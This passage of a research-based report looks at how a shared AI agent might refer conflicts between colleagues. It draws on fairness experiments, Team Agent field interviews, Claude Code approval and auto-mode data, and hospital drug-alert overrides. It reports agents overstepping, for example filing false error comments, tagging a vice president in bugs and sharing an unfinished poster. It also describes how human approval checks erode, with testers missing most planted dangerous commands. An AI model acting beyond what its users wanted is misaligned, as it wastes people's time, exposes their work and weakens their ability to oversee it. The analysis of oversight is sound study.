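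The larger guarantees didn't significantly change the teams' scores, and the median score was higher with them. That is encouraging for a team that wants to guarantee Ben some time on the test machine every day, though a 30-turn game can't rule out a modest drop in performance. Weaker players also tended to score less per turn when they had fewer turns. Claure and colleagues suggest that these players may have tried less hard, which an agent could mistake for a lack of skill.

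### The part played by reasons

The four comparisons differ in what they changed:

| Study | Outcome | A say | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Baykal, chores | Could differ between the two methods | Private numbers or open discussion | People heard one another's wishes only in the discussion |
| Uhde and colleagues, 2020 | Reader wins or loses under both methods | System or both colleagues decide | One sentence in every case |
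| Uhde and colleagues, 2022 | Left open | System decides, or colleagues try first | Colleagues could exchange them when they tried first |
| Claure and colleagues | Varied by the guaranteed share | None | None; players had to guess the system's strategy |

None of these experiments tests what an explanation adds when the outcome and people's say in it stay the same. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) treats transparency and control over the outcome as separate features of an algorithm that divides goods among people. A team can likewise have an agent explain its decisions without letting anyone change them.

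The nurses' interviews suggest that explaining decisions helps. One nurse thought there would be less resentment if the planner discussed problems openly, because people could understand why a request had failed. But the same nurse didn't want to tell everyone why she needed to swap a shift. The explanation that would satisfy someone whose request was refused often includes private information about the colleague whose request was granted. The descriptions in the 2020 experiment avoided this problem by giving only the general type of reason, such as that the colleague's need seemed higher. An agent could do the same, although such a short explanation would be hard to challenge.

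### Who gains from a discussion

The preference for discussion varied between participants. Lee and Baykal asked people whether they tended to lead group discussions and whether they had less influence than others. Those who considered themselves influential rated the group's result as much fairer after a discussion, while those who said they had little influence rated the two methods about the same. The effect was at the edge of statistical significance and didn't appear in people's ratings of their own chores, so it would need repeating before a team relied on it.

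The interviews show how influence can give someone an advantage. One participant who took the lead at the start recalled, "I was able to get my pick of tasks". Another stayed quiet while the others chose and ended up washing the dishes. In the earlier study, about a quarter of the participants valued the website because they could tell it that somebody had contributed less and avoid an awkward conversation with the group.

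This doesn't contradict the finding that people want to settle matters themselves. People may value a discussion and still end up with the dishes, and they may not complain because they agreed to the result. If a shared agent refers every conflict to the requesters, a hesitant colleague could lose regularly while everybody reports that the process is fair. So a monthly review of small losses would have to include what people agreed to among themselves.

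In *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work*, Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2021) followed a group of about fifteen staff in a German retirement home for nine months. A tablet app let the staff request free time and see their colleagues' requests. When requests conflicted, the app was supposed to notify those involved and leave them to talk.

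Nobody used that function. Staff looked at the calendar before they made private plans, borrowed help from other groups, and followed a rule that whoever worked at Christmas had New Year off. The researchers found only one conflict that these practices could not resolve. Three qualified nurses, including the group's leader, wanted to go on the same staff outing. The general manager gave the leader a place and drew lots between the other two. The loser accepted the result, and the winner then called in sick and didn't go.

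There were few conflicts partly because some people asked for little. One person made 26 requests and five made none. A woman who saw her partner only every second weekend made a single request in nine months because she was "too proud" to ask for more. Another worked on her birthday without telling anyone. Her leader found out a few days later and started a birthday calendar, and both of the group's leaders regularly encouraged people to ask for free days. A shared agent can't weigh requests that people never make, or refer them to anyone as conflicts.

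However, an app or agent can also make it easier to ask. Some staff said they hesitated to bother their leader with every request and hoped to enter a somewhat important appointment in the app instead.

### From these experiments to a shared agent

The stakes in most of these studies were low. The Tetris players earned a dollar, and the people in the kitchen were strangers who spent about an hour together for ten dollars. The health workers in the two shift experiments knew the problem from experience but rated imagined decisions. No experiment had the same person lose to the same colleague week after week. The retirement home study followed real decisions for longer, but the researchers picked a group with a good atmosphere, and the group kept using its old paper notebook for requests alongside the app.

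People's ratings of a decision may also differ from how they act on it. They may call it unfair but comply, or say they accept it but work around it. The second leader in the retirement home granted requests partly because some people who are refused a day off don't show up.

None of these experiments involved a language model, so people might receive its decisions better or worse than the ones tested. Spliddit accepted only numbers, and an ordinary scheduling system can't take into account that one nurse could move dinner with a friend to Thursday while the other can't move a concert. An agent that talks to both nurses could find that out, which might remove some of the advantage of negotiation. But some participants called a result fair because they had agreed to it, and they would still lack that reason if the agent listened carefully and then decided alone.

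## Field observation: what interruptions and approval requests cost

The referral test treats the burden of asking Dana and the quality of her answer as fixed. In a working team, both probably depend on how often the agent asks and whether its earlier messages were worth reading. Studies with scripted users or hour-long laboratory sessions can't show much about this, but there are records of people who worked with agents or automatic warnings for days, months or years.

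### An agent in the team chat

Team Agent, which Qadri and colleagues studied, is the closest case to Ana and Ben's. The paper doesn't name the company where teams used it, but all the authors work at Google, and some of them built the agent. Over five months, more than 20 teams used it in their chats, documents and bug trackers, and it gave more than 11,000 responses. It could act without being asked, for example by filing a bug after reading a discussion.

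Three of the authors, who did not help build the agent, interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026. They deliberately chose people with good and bad opinions of it, so the interviews show what can happen but not how often. Four of the 17 had used the agent for only a week.

One of the agent's more disruptive interventions was a batch of comments on a team's documents. It mistook differences between versions for contradictions and asked for corrections. The next morning, the team found notifications about errors that didn't exist, which one participant said "stole time away from a lot of developers". The agent also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, shared a link to a poster that its author wasn't ready to show, and sent somebody a private message objecting to the tone of a sarcastic joke.

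Users were happier when the agent managed the conversation in a busy chat. When it asked two people who were dominating a channel of 1,500 people to move to a side thread, one participant thought it had "acted very nicely". It told one participant privately that their work had drifted from the team's plan. When a technical lead asked for good design documents, the agent found one that had been lost in the chat for a month, and the lead approved it.

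The same intervention could be welcome in one discussion and annoying in another. One participant appreciated the agent's suggestion to turn a long exchange into a meeting. Another described a discussion in which colleagues were only adding points of view, but the agent mistook them for opponents and offered to arrange a meeting. A third pointed out that such an offer creates a social obligation, because someone then has to decline a meeting that neither colleague wanted.

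A false report of a conflict can therefore waste more time than it takes to read. Suppose Ben only asks whether the fix is ready, and the agent tells Ana that he objects to her notice. She may write to him to defend the notice, and he then has to explain that he never objected.

One participant also described a bystander effect. When the agent responded to a request for help, colleagues assumed that someone was dealing with the problem and said nothing, even if the agent's response didn't help. Something similar could happen when the agent posts a referral to Ana, Ben and Dana together, since each may expect one of the others to answer.

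Mistakes also changed how people treated later messages. One participant learned early to ignore the agent, and another felt obliged to watch everything it did. If Ben ignores the agent's messages, act and notify becomes much riskier, because he is unlikely to object in time. Other participants moved sensitive conversations, such as those about hiring, to chats without the agent. The agent would then miss some of the decisions it needs, and might refer a conflict that Ana and Ben had already settled.

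An agent that loses people's trust may be slow to regain it. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), 30 students and professionals rated an agent's behavior over a simulated week. Their trust fell when the agent repeatedly did more or less than they wanted, and better behavior afterwards didn't necessarily restore it. The participants were rating described events, but their ratings fit the interviews. Several of Team Agent's users thought it should have started with small tasks and earned the right to do more, and one team limited it to internal chats, where mistakes were easy to correct.

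### When the interruption comes

In the same rating study, participants were willing to accept correct help only 26.7 percent of the time when it competed with their current work. They were willing to accept help prepared overnight 97.8 percent of the time, even if they had to revise it in the morning. This suggests that the agent should do Chika's report overnight and raise any questions when she arrives. The finding is less useful for the outage notice, which can't wait until then.

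*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional developers doing their actual work in a programming environment with an assistant that offered unrequested suggestions for improving their code. Developers engaged with 52 percent of the suggestions that came just after a commit, when they had saved a finished piece of work. They dismissed 62 percent of those that came mid-task, such as when they had just declined one of the assistant's edits. Timing may not explain all of this, because somebody who has just rejected the assistant's idea might not want another one at any time.

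Developers in the study took 45.4 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion they hadn't requested, and 101.4 seconds to interpret one they had. The assistant intervened 229 times in all, or about three times per developer per day, so interpreting every suggestion at the faster speed would have taken each developer a little over two minutes a day.

That reading time is short, but it doesn't include the time a developer needs to get back into the interrupted work, which could easily be longer. In the earlier batching example, breaking Dana's concentration accounted for 10 of the 15 dollars that a question cost, an assumption that Kuo and colleagues' timings don't test. A referral would probably also take longer to read than a code suggestion, since Dana has to understand two requests and what happens if she refuses either.

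### What a 97 percent approval rate can mean

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests may have been harmless and approving them correct, or users may have stopped reading them.

The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Suppose 5 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, and users also reject 25 harmless ones because they want something done differently. If they catch all five dangerous requests, they approve 97.0 percent of the total. If they catch only one, four dangerous commands run, and the approval rate rises only to 97.4 percent.

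To find out whether people read permission requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

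Repeated prompts seem to have made the testers less careful, but that can't be the main reason for their mistakes, because they missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. They worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no project of their own to lose. Dana would presumably read more carefully if the command could delete her own status page. The testers who answered 50 prompts might also have been the ones who clicked quickly from the start.

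Anthropic published these results in support of auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most approval prompts. The check blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

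A check like this could spare Dana many questions about whether a command is safe, but it can't settle whose request to follow. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It might stop Ana's notice because it would go to the public, but the team would still have to decide between her and Ben.

Many users also avoid the prompts. Sixty-two percent had at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips checks. A person who turns off a personal agent's questions mostly takes the risk herself. If Ana could turn off a shared agent's questions, Ben would also lose his chance to object.

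Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also contains more choices that a careful reader could dislike. Users may therefore consider a question about what the notice should say more carefully than a request to run the command that publishes it, and the question would come before the agent had done the work.

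### Doctors and drug alerts

Hospitals have a much longer record of the same problem. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software may warn about an allergy, a dangerous combination or the dose, and the doctor can override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, the earliest with data from 2000. Doctors overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts, depending on the study. Reviewers judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of the overrides they checked to be appropriate, meaning the doctor had an acceptable reason to go ahead.

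The results for different types of alert show why an override rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate. They come from a study of outpatients by Nanji and colleagues, one of the 23. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that were inappropriate, assuming the overrides the reviewers judged were typical.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
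|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. Override rates alone would give a hospital no reason to treat the two differently. Poly and colleagues suggest that hospitals start by revising the types of alert that doctors override appropriately, such as those for allergies and duplicate drugs.

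Reviewers in different studies judged very different shares of the overrides appropriate, ranging from none to 95 percent for interactions between drugs. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed with one another, so the differences probably come from the criteria, patients and software. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and the review lists all five as finding more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

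*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined two Saudi hospitals where decision support software produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs doctors ordered for inpatients. Across inpatients and outpatients, doctors overrode 95 percent of alerts, and the records gave no reason for 37.7 percent.

A doctor who overrides an alert to prescribe a drug may still follow the alert's advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at another Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 drug interaction alerts. In 33 percent of the overrides, the doctors gave as their reason that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in 27.1 percent that they would adjust the dose as recommended. But choosing a reason from a menu is also a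 quick way to close the alert, so these reasons alone don't prove that the doctors followed the advice.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that too many false alarms can lead doctors to override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that could prevent harm. A shared agent strictly instructed to report conflicts could create the same habit if it raised as many false alarms as GPT-4o did in the writing tests.

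A team that wants its agent to ask less often therefore needs to know which questions are useless. If Dana always gives the same answer about who gets the meeting room, and a colleague who checks a sample of her answers agrees with them, the agent can use that answer as a rule. If she always approves notices to customers, somebody should check whether she reads the notices before letting the agent send them without asking.

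### From approving to watching

People also supervise an agent differently as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by the number of sessions they had completed, using data from before auto mode became the default. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

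Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but now do so by intervening when something goes wrong rather than by approving each step. But people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, and they may give Claude harder tasks that need more correction. Either would affect the comparison even if nobody changed with experience.

Claude also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asks for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. In a large sample of its stops, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent), while 13 percent were to clarify a request and 11 percent to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include disagreements between users, as one would expect for an agent that usually works for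 one person.

People most often interrupted Claude to supply technical context or corrections (32 percent). In those cases Claude could presumably have asked a useful question but didn't. The percentages are approximate because Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Watching and intervening works well when an agent has one user, because she knows what she asked for and can see when the work goes wrong. With a shared agent, the person watching may notice only the problems that affect her. If Ana watches the agent's checklist as it runs, she will stop it when it gets the number of affected customers wrong, but she has less reason to stop it when it publishes before Ben has finished his check. Ben could stop it in an open thread like Claude Tag's, but only if he happens to be reading. A team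 that moves from approvals to watching may therefore finish more work but give an advantage to whoever has time to watch.

In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that use Anthropic's models, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. This is encouraging for act and notify, and suggests that a team could require approval for irreversible steps without adding many prompts. But about half of the calls came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. Claude also judged each call separately, and a series of reversible changes can be hard to undo once colleagues have built on them.

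### How a referral differs from an approval prompt

A permission prompt usually asks one person about her own task, and she can approve it with a keystroke. When the agent refers Ana and Ben's conflict to Dana, she can't approve both requests, so she has to choose between two colleagues. That may make her read more carefully than Claude Code's users read permission prompts. But if the agent adds a recommendation, Dana only has to approve it. She might then accept recommendations as readily as those users accept commands, which is the rubber-stamping Aghion and Tirole describe.

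If the agent asks the requesters instead, it needs two replies. In the original example, one person answered in 20 minutes on average, and the referral cost 75 dollars, 15 for the interruption and 60 for the delay. Suppose Ana and Ben each take 20 minutes on average, independently of each other, and their times vary as in the simple queue. The slower reply then takes 30 minutes on average, so the delay costs 90 dollars and the two interruptions cost 30, for a total of 120. If Ana and Ben fail to agree half the time and the agent then asks Dana for another 75 dollars, the expected cost rises to 157.50.

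That sum leaves out friction between Ana and Ben. A developer rejecting a command or a doctor overriding an alert doesn't offend anyone. If Ana rejects Ben's request, he may take it personally, and the agent's message can make things worse by presenting a practical concern as opposition to her.

The agent could reduce the friction by asking each of them privately. Ben might then admit that he isn't sure the fix works, which he wouldn't want to tell the whole team. But the agent would have to decide what to do with that information. Team Agent's developers kept private conversations out of its context for group chats. One participant regretted this, because a good program manager acts on what people tell her privately without repeating it. An agent that did the same could make a better decision about the notice, but Ana couldn't challenge the reason for it because she wouldn't know what it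 was.

None of these field studies measured what happens when an agent refers a conflict between colleagues to people. Qadri and colleagues relied on what users said in interviews and didn't count conflicting requests or track how teams resolved them. Anthropic's data mostly concern people supervising their own work, and the hospital studies concern doctors who disagree with software. So the 13.6 percent of dangerous commands that testers caught doesn't predict how often Dana would notice a bad recommendation.

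Qadri and colleagues suggest that researchers use agents' logs to study friction in groups. Team Agent's deployment produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, which may well include requests that couldn't all be met. Researchers could use the log to see how long such requests waited and who replied, but they would have to ask the colleagues involved whether they settled the matter in person or stopped speaking to each other.
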